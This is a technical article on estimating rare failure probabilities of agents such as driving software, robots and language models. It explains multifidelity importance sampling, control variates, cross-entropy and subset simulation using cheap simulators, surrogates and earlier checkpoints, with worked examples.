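# Estimating rare agent failures with cheap simulators and earlier agent versions

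## The estimation problem and the cheap sources that can help

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with probabilities too small to measure easily by counting. Engineers have long used it to estimate how often structures fail or communication networks lose data, and researchers now apply it to agents, meaning software that drives a car, controls a robot or carries out tasks with a language model. For an agent, the rare event is a failure, such as a collision, a fall or a harmful answer. Counting failures over many runs can be impractical because each trustworthy run may need a detailed simulator, a physical robot or a human supervisor, and an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs will pass nearly all of them.

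Much of the work on this problem bases part of the estimate on a cheap source, meaning anything that takes fewer resources than the target evaluation but still carries information about it. Examples include a coarse simulator, a neural network that imitates the simulator, and an earlier version of the same agent. How much any of them saves depends on whether it fails in the same places as the target, which is hard to check when the target has had few failures so far.

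### Runs, scenarios and the failure probability

A run starts from a scenario, written x: the shape of a track, the speed of a pedestrian, the pose in which a humanoid robot begins. The tester can choose x. More randomness enters during the run, through the environment and through the agent's own random choices, and the tester can neither set nor observe it; call it Z. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write the outcome as C = c(x, Z), an indicator that equals 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the average of that indicator,

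p = E[c(X, Z)],

where X follows the nominal distribution, the distribution of scenarios and disturbances under which p has its meaning. If pedestrians step into the road twice as often, p changes although the agent has not. Building a realistic nominal distribution from data or expert judgement is a hard problem in its own right, and the methods discussed here take the distribution as given.

The division between x and Z is partly a matter of convenience. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) puts all the randomness into x, which becomes a trajectory of disturbances, one for each time step. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a language model with a fixed prompt. There the random draw is the text, produced one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the model's own token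 probabilities supply the nominal distribution. Very small values of p matter, according to the same paper, because a one-in-a-billion failure will happen many times if a billion people keep agents running.

### What counting costs

Plain Monte Carlo means running the agent N times on nominal draws and dividing the number of failures by N. The estimate is right on average, so the only issue is its scatter. A single indicator C has variance p(1 − p), and the mean of N independent ones has variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate as a fraction of the true value:

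relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

If an agent fails with probability p, N independent runs produce Np failures on average, and the relative error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√(Np). A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. For p = 0.00001, that means about 10 million runs. Biondini (2015) does the same calculation for p = 0.000001 in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* and gets 100 million runs.

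*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested driving software in pairs of simulators. Each emergency-braking test took about 30 seconds in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, and a highway scenario took 320 seconds in BeamNG.tech, another detailed simulator. At those speeds, ten million runs would occupy one machine for more than nine years for the braking tests and about a century for the highway scenario. Even agents that fail much more often need many test runs. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a controller for the four-legged Go2 robot fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so a tester needs some 2,800 runs to expect one failure and 280,000 to expect a hundred.

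An evaluation with too few runs will usually find no failures. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np), so an agent with p = 0.00001 has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 runs without failing. Uesato and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even testing it for 300,000 episodes, more than were used to train it, would have an over 5% chance of finding no falls.

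### Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur

Corso and colleagues distinguish "falsification", the search for any disturbance that makes the system fail, from estimating the probability of failure. A third task, finding the single most likely failure, falls between them. A developer needs falsification to debug an agent, but a regulator or a company deciding whether to deploy it needs an estimate of p.

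Finding a failure and estimating the failure probability p require different strategies. Uesato and colleagues observe that if a tester knew the chance of failure in every scenario, the fastest way to produce a failure would be to run the worst scenario repeatedly. The tester would learn almost nothing about p from those runs, because p is an average over all scenarios. To estimate p efficiently, the tester needs good coverage, meaning an adequate probability of sampling each kind of failure the agent has.

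A high count of failures can mislead for the same reason. In the braking scenario, Sorokin and colleagues' method found failures in about 60% of its tests, compared with 20% for a search that used only the detailed simulator. Neither figure estimates p, because an evolutionary search selected for dangerous scenarios and the counts don't correct for how improbable those scenarios were. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that finding one failure in a language model is not the same as estimating its probability. Search results can still help with estimation by showing where to sample, but only if the tester keeps track of the probabilities.

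### Kinds of cheap source

The most familiar cheap source is a low-fidelity simulator, which needs less computation but is less accurate than the high-fidelity simulator the tester trusts. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, built several pairs of these simulators around one scene, a car approaching a crosswalk as a pedestrian steps out. One low-fidelity version advances in steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1. Another rounds every state variable to one decimal place, and a third switches off the tracker, the filter that smooths the car's noisy measurements of the pedestrian. Fidelity is relative to whichever simulator the tester has decided to trust. For the last pair, they added a perception system that builds a map from simulated lidar (laser ranging), and the previous high-fidelity simulator became the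 low-fidelity one.

Simulating the sensors often takes up much of the computing time, so many cheap simulators skip them and give the agent the true positions of everything around it. Sorokin and colleagues compare CARLA, with lidar perception and rigid-body physics, against a simulator with ground-truth perception and a simple kinematic model of the car. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the cheap simulator of a ground robot assumes perfect position and velocity readings, leaves out most of the robot's software, and does not model wheel slip. In the tests by Sorokin and colleagues, the simpler simulator ran only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed one, which limits how much time any method can save by using it.

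Learned approximations can take far less computation per query. The simplest kind is a function fitted to inputs and outputs of the full simulator, which predicts a scenario's outcome without simulating the run. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018) call this a data-fit model in *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization*. Robotics researchers also train world models, networks that predict what a robot's cameras would show after each action, so that a control policy can be run on the predictions as if they came from a simulator.

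An earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the agent from some point in its training, takes as much compute to run in the high-fidelity simulator as the final agent. But weaker versions fail more often, so finding each failure takes fewer runs, and training may already have left records of thousands of their runs. Uesato and colleagues use this approach, and explicitly assume that earlier agents fail in ways related to those of the final agent.

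Methods differ in what they need a source to have in common with the target. A simplified simulator or a world model runs the same agent and can usually start from the same scenario, so a tester can pair the runs. *PrimeSim* (2026) starts its world model and its reference simulator from the same 300 initial states, and *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs logged drives on real roads with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes. Sharing random seeds is harder because two simulators can use different random inputs. A simulator with 0.5-second steps needs 10 disturbances where its finer counterpart needs 50, so Koren and colleagues had to repeat each coarse disturbance five times to get a sequence of the right length. Their lidar simulator also adds noise to distance readings that the simpler simulator does not model.

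With checkpoints, the agent's behaviour differs, but the simulator, the scenarios and the verdict can all stay the same. If the agents choose their actions at random, each version assigns a probability to every action that another version took. A tester can use the ratio of those probabilities to reweight old runs as evidence about a new agent.

### Why the cheap source cannot simply stand in for the target

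Given a simulator that is a hundred times cheaper, the obvious plan is to use it for everything. Let p_L be the agent's failure probability in the cheap simulator. After M cheap runs, the mean squared error as an estimate of p is

p_L(1 − p_L)/M + (p_L − p)².

More runs shrink the random part, on the left, toward zero but don't change the squared gap between the two failure probabilities. Suppose p is 0.00001 and p_L is 0.000004. Ten million cheap runs yield about 40 failures and a random error of 16%, and a billion yield about 4,000 failures and a random error of 1.6%. The tester then has a precise estimate that is 60% too low, and nothing in the data reveals the error. Peherstorfer and colleagues write that simply replacing the high-fidelity model gains speed, but the resulting accuracy is typically unknown. The methods they survey all keep using the high-fidelity model for that reason.

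The gap equals the probability of spurious failures (only the cheap run fails) minus the probability of missed ones (only the expensive run fails). The two can cancel, so a small gap does not show that the simulators fail in the same scenarios. When Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators of each pair, the verdicts agreed in 62% to 79% of cases, depending on the driving system, but almost all the agreement was on passes. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, and for each driving system fewer than 26% of the failures in either simulator recurred in the other. Some of these scenarios came from a search, so the percentages do not carry over to nominal conditions, but they give little reason to expect p_L to be close to p.

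High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a good estimate of p either. If p is 0.00001, a data-fit model that labels every scenario safe is correct 99.999% of the time, but its estimate of p is zero. A tiny failure region can lie entirely within the model's remaining error. Li's dissertation on structural reliability, *Efficient estimation of failure probability*, makes the strong claim that straightforward sampling of a surrogate model can give wrong results however accurate the surrogate is.

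The same caution applies to world models, which have become good at the related task of ranking policies. *PrimeSim* ranked eight robot policies in the same order as the reference simulator, with success rates off by 2.8 percentage points on average. Those policies succeeded in 29% to 85% of their runs, so the error hardly matters for choosing among them. But it is 2,800 times as large as a failure probability of 0.00001, and 300 runs per policy are too few to measure a probability that small. There are also signs that world models often overstate success. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline world models tended to show failed grasps as completed ones. The paper's training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that policies scored slightly higher in the learned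 simulator than on the real robot in three of its four tasks. A tester who took such scores at face value would underestimate p.

### Two ways to keep the expensive verdict

Importance sampling uses the cheap source to decide where the expensive runs go. The tester draws scenarios from a proposal q, a distribution that makes failures common, and multiplies each result by its importance weight w(x), the nominal probability of the draw divided by its probability under q:

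estimate of p = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) Cᵢ.

Suppose every failure occurs in one type of scenario that makes up 0.1% of nominal driving, and the agent fails in 1% of those, so that p = 0.00001. If q draws that type half the time, its weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and 20,000 runs yield about 100 failures and an estimate of 100 × 0.002/20,000 = 0.00001. The relative error is again 10%, but with 20,000 runs instead of 10 million. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) explains that the high-fidelity model still determines what counts as a failure, so mistakes in the cheap source reduce efficiency but do not bias the result, as long as q includes every scenario in which the agent can fail. Biondini warns that a badly chosen proposal can give a larger variance than plain Monte Carlo, and that one that neglects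 a kind of failure will usually produce an estimate that is too low.

A control variate leaves the nominal distribution alone and uses the cheap source to cancel some of the luck of the draw. The tester runs the same N scenarios in both simulators, writes Gᵢ for the cheap verdict, and gets p_L from a much larger batch of cheap runs:

estimate of p = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ − β [(1/N) Σ Gᵢ − p_L].

Suppose a million paired runs produce 14 failures in the expensive simulator and 24 in the cheap one, while the larger batch of cheap runs gives p_L = 0.00002, or 20 failures per million. The paired sample evidently contained more hard scenarios than average. With β = 0.5, the correction removes two failures and lowers the estimate from 0.000014 to 0.000012. The bracketed difference between the two cheap failure rates averages to zero however good or bad the cheap simulator is, so a fixed β introduces no bias.

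*Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) notes that importance sampling changes the distribution of the runs, while control variates keep it. Keeping the same distribution is a handicap when failures are very rare. If p and p_L are both near 0.00001, a thousand paired nominal runs will almost certainly contain no failure in either simulator. The formula then returns β times p_L, and the tester has no data from which to choose β.

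## Using a cheap simulator to choose where the expensive one is run

Where failures are too rare for a control variate to help, a coarse simulator can still be used to search for them. It can run millions of nominal scenarios, and the tester can use the hundred or so in which the agent fails to decide where a high-fidelity run is likely to be informative. Peherstorfer, Cui, Marzouk and Willcox developed this idea into a method in 2016, called multifidelity importance sampling. Most later variants change one step of it.

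### The method step by step

Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox, in *Combining multiple surrogate models to accelerate failure probability estimation*, set out the procedure for models of beams and shock waves, but it works the same way for an agent. In a simple crosswalk test, a scenario x might consist of two numbers: how fast the pedestrian walks, and how far away the car is when the pedestrian steps out. The tester then

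1. draws n scenarios from the nominal distribution and runs the cheap simulator on each;
2. keeps the scenarios in which the agent failed;
3. fits a probability density q, the proposal, to those scenarios;
4. draws m new scenarios from q and runs only the expensive simulator on them;
5. averages the verdicts with the usual importance weights, w(x) = π(x)/q(x), where π is the nominal density.

If a cheap run costs c_L and an expensive run costs c_H, then n cheap runs and m expensive runs cost n·c_L + m·c_H in total. Fitting q takes little time compared with the runs.

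Step 3 usually uses a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped densities, each with its own centre and spread. In the crosswalk test, one density might cover fast walkers who appear just ahead of the car, and another slow walkers who are still in the lane when it arrives. The standard fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, alternates between calculating how likely each density is to have produced each failing scenario and adjusting each density's centre and spread to match the scenarios it probably produced. The tester needs the fitted mixture, and not just a list of recorded failures, to generate new scenarios and calculate q(x) for each.

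The fit also needs enough failures, especially when a scenario has many inputs. The 2016 method therefore raises n if the cheap runs produce too few. If they produce none, Peherstorfer and colleagues set q equal to the nominal density, so the expensive runs become plain Monte Carlo.

### Why a wrong cheap simulator does not bias the estimate

Let c̄(x) be the chance that the agent fails in scenario x in the expensive simulator. Once q is fixed, the expected value of a single weighted result is

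E[w(X)C] = ∫ c̄(x) · (π(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx = ∫ c̄(x) π(x) dx = p.

The proposal q cancels in the estimate's expected value, so the cheap simulator's mistakes don't bias the estimate as long as q is positive in every scenario where the agent can fail. Chaudhuri and Willcox use a slightly stronger condition, that q is positive wherever the nominal density is. A tester can check this condition without knowing where the agent fails.

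The mistakes reappear in the variance of the estimate, which is

(1/m) [ ∫ c̄(x) π(x)²/q(x) dx − p² ].

A spurious failure in the cheap simulator sends expensive runs to scenarios that the agent handles well, which wastes those runs but does no other harm. A missed failure is worse because it leaves q small where the agent does fail, and a small q in the denominator makes the integral large. If failure depended only on the scenario, the ideal proposal would be the nominal distribution restricted to the failing scenarios. Every draw would then fail with the same weight, p, and one run would give the exact answer. Chaudhuri and Willcox point out that nobody can build this proposal because its formula already contains p, so the cheap simulator's failures are used to approximate it.

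A Gaussian density is never zero, so a fitted Gaussian mixture meets the support condition however badly it fits, but a single test can still give a poor estimate. Suppose one kind of failure accounts for 0.000003 of a total p of 0.00001, and q gives it a probability of one in a billion. A draw of that kind would carry a weight of about 3,000. In 400 runs, the tester has a one in 2.5 million chance of seeing it, and the estimate would then be at least 7.5, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Otherwise, the estimate will tend to be 30% too low. It is correct only on average over endless repetitions. To guard against this, testers often mix some nominal draws into q.

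Peherstorfer and colleagues tested how an inaccurate cheap model affects importance sampling, using a simulated beam of random length that fails with probability p = 0.0005. They built one cheap model from 100 simulations of beams with different lengths, and deliberately built another around a single length so that it would be inaccurate elsewhere. They ran each cheap model 100,000 times to construct a proposal distribution. The first proposal did about as well as one constructed with the expensive model. The second had a sharp peak near the single length, and even with 100,000 expensive runs its mean squared error stayed near p², the same as estimating zero every time. That is a relative error of about 100%, compared with about 14% for plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs.

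### A budget for a failure probability of 0.00001

The number of runs the method saves depends on how much the two simulators' failures overlap, which is measured by recall and precision. Recall is the probability that the cheap simulator fails given that the expensive one does, and precision is the probability that the expensive simulator fails given that the cheap one does. Suppose the expensive simulator fails with probability p = 0.00001, recall is 1 and precision is 0.2. The cheap simulator then catches every real failure and raises four false alarms for each one, so it fails with probability p_L = 0.00001/0.2 = 0.00005.

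To keep the arithmetic clean, let the tester draw scenarios exactly from the cheap failure set, meaning from the nominal distribution restricted to scenarios that fail in the cheap simulator. Every draw has the same weight, p_L, and one expensive run in five ends in failure. The estimate is p_L times the observed fraction of failures, and its relative error is

√((1 − 0.2)/(0.2m)) = 2/√m.

Estimating the failure probability with a 10% error takes m = 400 runs. The tester should see about 80 failures in those runs, which gives an estimate of 0.00005 × 80/400 = 0.00001. Plain Monte Carlo needs 10 million runs for the same accuracy.

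That comparison leaves out p_L, which the tester doesn't know either. Estimating it to within 10% by counting failures takes about 100 of them, and therefore 2 million cheap runs. The errors in the two factors are independent, so 10% in each gives about 14% in the product. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, derive the same split for a more general proposal distribution. Part of the variance shrinks with the number of expensive runs, part with the number of cheap runs, and a usually negligible remainder with both.

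With 2 million cheap runs for every 400 expensive ones, the cheap runs cost more in total unless each is at least 5,000 times cheaper. A tester who knows the cost ratio can choose how many of each to run. The table gives the cheapest combination that brings the combined error to 10%.

| Cheap runs for the price of one expensive run | Expensive runs | Cheap runs | Total cost, in expensive runs | Share of cost in cheap runs |
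|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 | 2.3 million | 26,000 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 2.9 million | 4,200 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 800 | 4 million | 1,600 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 490 | 10.9 million | 600 | 18% |

All four totals are far below 10 million, but only the last is close to the 400 runs the calculation started from. In the driving simulators that Sorokin and colleagues compared, an expensive run takes at most four times the resources of a cheap one, which is well below the smallest ratio in the table. At that ratio, 2 million cheap runs take the same resources as 500,000 expensive ones.

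The table also assumes that drawing from the cheap failure set takes little extra computation. The most obvious way to do it, collecting failing scenarios from the nominal cheap runs, takes 8 million runs to find 400 of them. This amounts to screening, in which the tester draws nominal scenarios and skips the expensive run whenever the agent passes the cheap one. Reaching 10% then takes 10 million cheap runs, as many as plain Monte Carlo would need, plus 500 expensive ones, so the total cost can fall by no more than the price ratio.

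Fitting a density q avoids this, because q can generate any number of new scenarios near the old failures. It also removes the need for p_L, since the weights are π(x)/q(x). The fit still needs enough failures from the cheap simulator, and at p_L = 0.00005 even 20 failures take 400,000 runs on average. The proposal is also looser, because the bell-shaped components of q extend beyond the cheap simulator's failure set and cover the inside unevenly, so 400 runs of the expensive simulator will usually not be enough.

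### Combining several cheap models

In the beam test, both cheap models ran without errors, and nothing in their output showed that one of them was useless. A tester choosing among a coarse simulator, a simplified one and a neural network has the same problem, and finding out which gives the best proposal would use up the expensive runs that the method is supposed to save.

Peherstorfer and colleagues' answer is to use all of them at once. With k cheap models, they fit a proposal qᵢ to the failures of each and then draw from the average,

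q_mix(x) = (1/k) Σ qᵢ(x).

Since q_mix is never smaller than qᵢ/k, no weight can be more than k times its value under the best single proposal. The ratio qᵢ(x)/q_mix(x) averages exactly 1 over draws from q_mix, because every density integrates to 1, so the estimator can use the ratio's deviations from 1 as control variates to cancel some random error. With the best coefficients on these deviations, the variance is at most k times that of the best single proposal with the same number of runs of the expensive simulator. A tester who adds one worthless model to one good one therefore needs, at worst, twice as many expensive runs to reach the same variance.

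The measured penalty was smaller. In the beam test, the mixed estimator was about as accurate as the good model alone. It did equally well on a simulated shock wave with a failure probability of 0.0012, using three cheap models, one of which was a poor match. The control variates made little difference in either test, so most of the benefit came from the averaging. However, every cheap model has to run n times, which matters when cheap runs already take up most of the computation.

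*Multifidelity probability estimation via fusion of estimators* (Kramer, Marques and colleagues, 2019) keeps the proposals separate. Each proposal has its own runs of the expensive simulator, which give an estimate Pᵢ with variance σᵢ². The paper then combines the estimates with weights proportional to 1/σᵢ². If the estimates are independent, the combined variance is 1/Σ(1/σᵢ²), which is lower than the variance of any single estimate. The formula requires only unbiased estimates and their variances, so some of the estimates can come from methods other than importance sampling.

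The main test is a simulated hydrogen flame that fails when its temperature exceeds 2,430 K, which has a probability of about 0.00084. The crudest of three cheap models never reached that temperature in 100,000 runs, so its proposal was simply the nominal distribution. The other two produced 13 and 17 failures in 20,000 runs each, enough to fit a single bell curve over the problem's two inputs. With 20,000 runs of the expensive model, the fused estimate had a relative error of 1.3%. Subset simulation, an established stepwise method that used only the expensive model, had an error of about 12% with the same number of runs, and plain Monte Carlo would have had about 24%.

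The crude model received a final weight of 0.1%, but it had already used a third of the expensive runs. Using those runs on the two good proposals instead would have reduced the error to about 1.1%. In a larger test, on a turbulent jet with five uncertain inputs, Kramer and colleagues cut computing time by 65% compared with importance sampling based on the expensive model alone.

Fusion is risky for agents that fail in several different ways. Its guarantee assumes the variances are known, but in practice the tester estimates them from the same runs. A proposal that misses one kind of failure tends to give an estimate that is too low and looks precise, so the formula gives it a large weight. Averaging the proposals is safer in this respect, because draws from one proposal can still include a failure that another misses.

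### Refining the cheap model before sampling

The cheap models so far have been fixed. If the cheap model is a function fitted to simulator output, the tester can also improve it before using it to choose the expensive runs, and the choice of inputs for the training runs matters a great deal. Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021) show this in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, using a standard test function with three inputs and six separate failure regions. They fit a Gaussian process, a form of regression that returns a prediction for each input and a measure of its uncertainty. When trained on 200 evenly spread points, it often missed some of the regions, and further expensive runs from the resulting proposal brought little improvement.

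They then trained another model on 30 spread-out points and chose the other 170 one at a time, each where the model's predicted chance of failure was closest to one half. This model correctly identified most of the failing inputs and estimated the failure probability more accurately with the same total number of runs.

In *CAMERA*, Renganathan, Rao and Navon (2022) let the algorithm choose the simulator as well as the scenario. They treat fidelity as another input to the Gaussian process, running from 0 for the version that needs the least computation to 1 for the most accurate. At each step, the algorithm calculates how much running a given scenario at a given fidelity is expected to help locate the failure boundary at fidelity 1, divides that by the computation the run needs, and chooses the pair with the highest ratio. When the computing budget runs out, the tester uses the Gaussian process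 to predict the outcomes of millions of scenarios, fits a Gaussian mixture to the predicted failures and uses that mixture for ordinary importance sampling.

In two synthetic tests, CAMERA located the failure boundary at least as well as a version that used only the expensive model, and it cost about 30,000 units compared with 55,000 for that version. These figures assume that the best model costs 11 times as much as the worst.

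In a turbine-blade test, the blade fails, with probability 0.0042, when the stress on it exceeds a limit. The stress never gets that high on the coarsest of three meshes, so a tester using the 2016 method with that mesh would have had no failures to keep. CAMERA could still use the coarse mesh because stress on it rises and falls with stress on the fine one. It ran only about 20% of its queries on the finest mesh, and for the same total computation its error was never larger than that of the version that used only the finest mesh. For a driving agent, the equivalent would be to model the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian instead of only whether they collide.

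The advantage was modest in the most realistic case, an aircraft wing in fast airflow. CAMERA used 38,614 units of compute compared with 44,667, or 14% less. This result comes from a single trial, and the true failure probability is unknown. Renganathan and colleagues also assume that repeating a run gives the same output. An agent that acts randomly, or a simulator with random sensor noise, breaks that assumption, and the Gaussian process would need an extra term for the noise.

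*An Adaptive Multi-Fidelity Sampling Framework for Safety Analysis of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Gong, Feng and Pan, 2022) applies a similar idea to driving. Its test scenario is a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane ahead, and the two inputs are the gap between the cars and how fast it is closing. The expensive and cheap simulators use the same car-following model with different time steps. Letting the algorithm choose between them roughly halved the computation needed to estimate the accident rate to a given accuracy. The rate is calculated from a model fitted to the simulation results, without a final round of reweighted expensive runs, so errors in the fitted model do not cancel as they would in importance sampling and instead carry over into the estimate. Those errors can be small with two inputs, but a scenario that specifies a disturbance at every time step is much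 harder to model.

### Using gradients when a scenario has many inputs

Gaussian mixtures have the same problem. In D dimensions, the covariance matrix of each Gaussian has D(D + 1)/2 parameters. In the crosswalk scene that Koren and colleagues used, a run lasts 50 time steps, so even one disturbance per step gives 1,275 parameters per Gaussian. The tester would have to fit these to perhaps a hundred failures from the cheap simulator.

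Cheng and Doostan avoid fitting a density altogether. They need a cheap model that returns a safety margin h(x), negative when the agent fails, and they use it to tilt the nominal density:

q(x) = π(x) · exp(−ℓ · tanh h(x)) / K.

The function tanh maps the margin into the range from −1 to 1, and the constant K makes q integrate to 1. A single parameter, ℓ, sets the strength of the tilt. At ℓ = 0 the proposal is the nominal distribution, and larger values draw more scenarios where the cheap model fails or nearly fails. Because tanh is bounded, q is positive in every scenario that can occur under the nominal distribution, and no weight can exceed K·exp(ℓ).

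To draw from q, they use a Langevin algorithm, which walks through the space of scenarios in small steps:

x_new = x − τ∇U(x) + √(2τ) · noise, with U(x) = ℓ · tanh h(x) − log π(x).

The gradient term moves the scenario toward failures in the cheap simulator and toward higher nominal probability, and the noise keeps it exploring. After each step, the algorithm accepts or rejects the move so that, over a long walk, the visited scenarios follow q. The method therefore needs a cheap simulator with a usable gradient. A neural network provides one automatically, but a driving simulator with many contacts and discrete decisions may not.

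The results depend heavily on the problem. In a test with eight inputs where the cheap model's failure probability was off by 36%, the method reduced the relative error to 1%, about a tenth of plain Monte Carlo's. With 1,000 inputs, the cheap model was off by 64% and the method by about 20%, and the method clearly beat plain Monte Carlo only up to about 300 expensive runs. In a heat-flow problem with 400 inputs and a neural network as the cheap model, the error fell from 85% to 65% with fewer than 100 expensive runs. Cheng and Doostan found a bias of about 2% in both large problems. The proof that importance sampling is unbiased assumes exact draws from q, but a walk of finite length gives only approximate ones.

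They also had to adjust what counts as a failure in the cheap model. In the 1,000-input problem, the expensive model fails when its output exceeds 20, but the cheap model's outputs are much lower, so they set its limit at 8 to make the two failure probabilities similar. Any tester can likewise count near misses in the cheap simulator as failures to reduce the chance of missing a failure.

Their experiments mainly cover failure probabilities between 1% and 5%, where plain Monte Carlo is still practical. At p = 0.00001, estimating K is itself a rare-event problem. In the example with recall 1 and precision 0.2, a tilt of ℓ ≈ 5 would put about half the draws in the cheap model's failure set, provided that the margin is large in nearly all scenarios. The tester would then need about 900 expensive runs instead of 400 for a 10% error, and about 500,000 cheap runs to estimate K to within 10%. But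 no weight would exceed about 2, so a failure that the cheap model missed could no longer have a weight in the thousands.

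## Moving in steps through simulators of rising accuracy

Fitting a proposal to a cheap simulator's failures works only if the simulator can produce some. If the agent fails there only 6 times in a billion runs, collecting 20 failures takes more than 3 billion runs, which is too many even for a cheap simulator. Peherstorfer, Willcox and colleagues report in *Multifidelity importance sampling methods for rare event simulation* (2017) that the one-step method works well for probabilities above one in 100,000 but is not enough for probabilities around one in a billion.

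The jump to the expensive simulator can also fail. If the agent fails in mostly different scenarios in the two simulators, the proposal may use every expensive run on scenarios that the agent handles well there. The tester then has a few hundred passes and no indication of where to look next.

Intermediate targets help with both problems. They require a safety margin h(x) that falls to zero when the agent fails, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian in the crosswalk test. The tester first looks for scenarios in which the car comes within, say, 4 metres, then uses those to find scenarios within 2 metres, and so on down to a collision. Each target is fairly common among scenarios that already meet the one before, so the tester never has to find a rare event in a single step. The tester can also do most of the early runs in a simulator that takes less compute, then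 switch to a more accurate one partway through.

### Carrying a proposal from one simulator to the next

The cross-entropy method applies this idea within a single simulator. The tester draws a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, which at first is just the nominal distribution, and sets a threshold t so that between 1% and 10% of the batch has a margin below it. The next proposal comes from a family of densities q_v, such as Gaussians, where v stands for the adjustable parameters. The tester picks the v that maximizes

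Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≤ t] · w(xᵢ) · log q_v(xᵢ),

where the bracket equals 1 for scenarios below the threshold and 0 for the rest, and w(xᵢ) is the usual importance weight. The next batch comes from the new proposal and gives a lower threshold. Once the threshold reaches zero, the tester fits a last proposal and uses it for ordinary importance sampling.

If every step lowers the threshold by at least δ, the number of steps cannot exceed the first threshold divided by δ, so starting closer to failure can eliminate whole batches of runs. Peherstorfer and colleagues use faster models to find a closer starting point. Their multifidelity version runs the entire procedure on the fastest model, then repeats it on each slower model in turn, starting from the previous model's finished proposal instead of the nominal distribution. Only the proposal's parameters pass from model to model. As in the one-step method,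 errors in the faster models do not bias the final estimate.

The gain was largest in a heat-flow problem with a failure probability of about 6 in a billion. With five versions of the model on successively finer meshes, the method ran almost 100 times faster than with the finest mesh alone, because most of the steps took place on coarse meshes. In a simulated chemical reaction with a failure probability of about one in a million, the number of steps on the most accurate model fell from about five to about one. Even a very crude model can speed up the search. For an aircraft's fuel consumption, Peherstorfer and colleagues interpolated linearly between 27 runs of the full model and located the one-in-a-million extreme up to ten times faster.

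The fast model's proposal is likely, but not certain, to give the search on the slow model a head start. The proof assumes a limit on how far the two models' outputs can differ near failure, and even then the proposal may do slightly worse than the nominal distribution, by an amount that grows with that limit. Héas (2018), in *Selecting Reduced Models in the Cross-Entropy Method*, adds that taking fewer steps on the slow model does not guarantee less total computation, because the method may use runs refining a proposal on one model, only to revise it on a more accurate one. He instead chooses, at each step, the simplest model whose error is provably small enough for the current threshold. This requires a computable bound on each model's error. Such bounds exist for some equations in physics, but one would be hard to derive for a driving simulator in which a neural network controls the car.

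### Carrying scenarios forward, and correcting for sets that are not nested

Subset simulation does without a fitted proposal, which makes it practical for scenarios with hundreds of inputs. It expresses p as a product. Let F₁ be the set of scenarios with a margin below the first threshold, F₂ the smaller set below the second, and so on down to F_L, the failures themselves. Then

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_(L−1)).

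The tester runs 1,000 nominal scenarios and sets the first threshold so that 100 of them fall below it, which makes the first factor 0.1. Each of those 100 is the seed for a Markov chain, which generates further scenarios by small random changes. If the inputs are standard normal variables, a candidate can be 0.8 times the current scenario plus 0.6 times fresh noise. The chain moves to the candidate if its margin is below the threshold and otherwise stays where it is. The resulting 1,000 scenarios all lie in F₁, and the 100 with the smallest margins define F₂.

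For p = 0.00001 this takes five levels and 4,600 runs. If the scenarios within each level were independent, the relative error would be about 21%, and plain Monte Carlo would need 2.2 million runs to match it. The real error is larger because scenarios in a chain resemble their neighbours.

*Multilevel Estimation of Rare Events* (Ullmann and Papaioannou, 2014) runs each level in a more accurate simulator than the one before. The set of scenarios at each level may then no longer lie inside the set at the previous level. In a driving simulator with steps of 0.5 seconds, a car at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres between steps, so the simulator can skip the moment when the car is closest to the pedestrian. A finer simulator would record a near miss in a scenario that the coarse one had already discarded as safe. Other scenarios look dangerous in the coarse simulator but turn out to be harmless.

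The product above then comes out too low, because it counts only failures that lie in every earlier set. The correction follows from writing the probability of the overlap between two sets in two ways:

P(F_(ℓ−1)) × P(F_ℓ | F_(ℓ−1)) = P(F_ℓ) × P(F_(ℓ−1) | F_ℓ).

Solving for P(F_ℓ) gives

P(F_ℓ) = P(F_(ℓ−1)) × P(F_ℓ | F_(ℓ−1)) / P(F_(ℓ−1) | F_ℓ).

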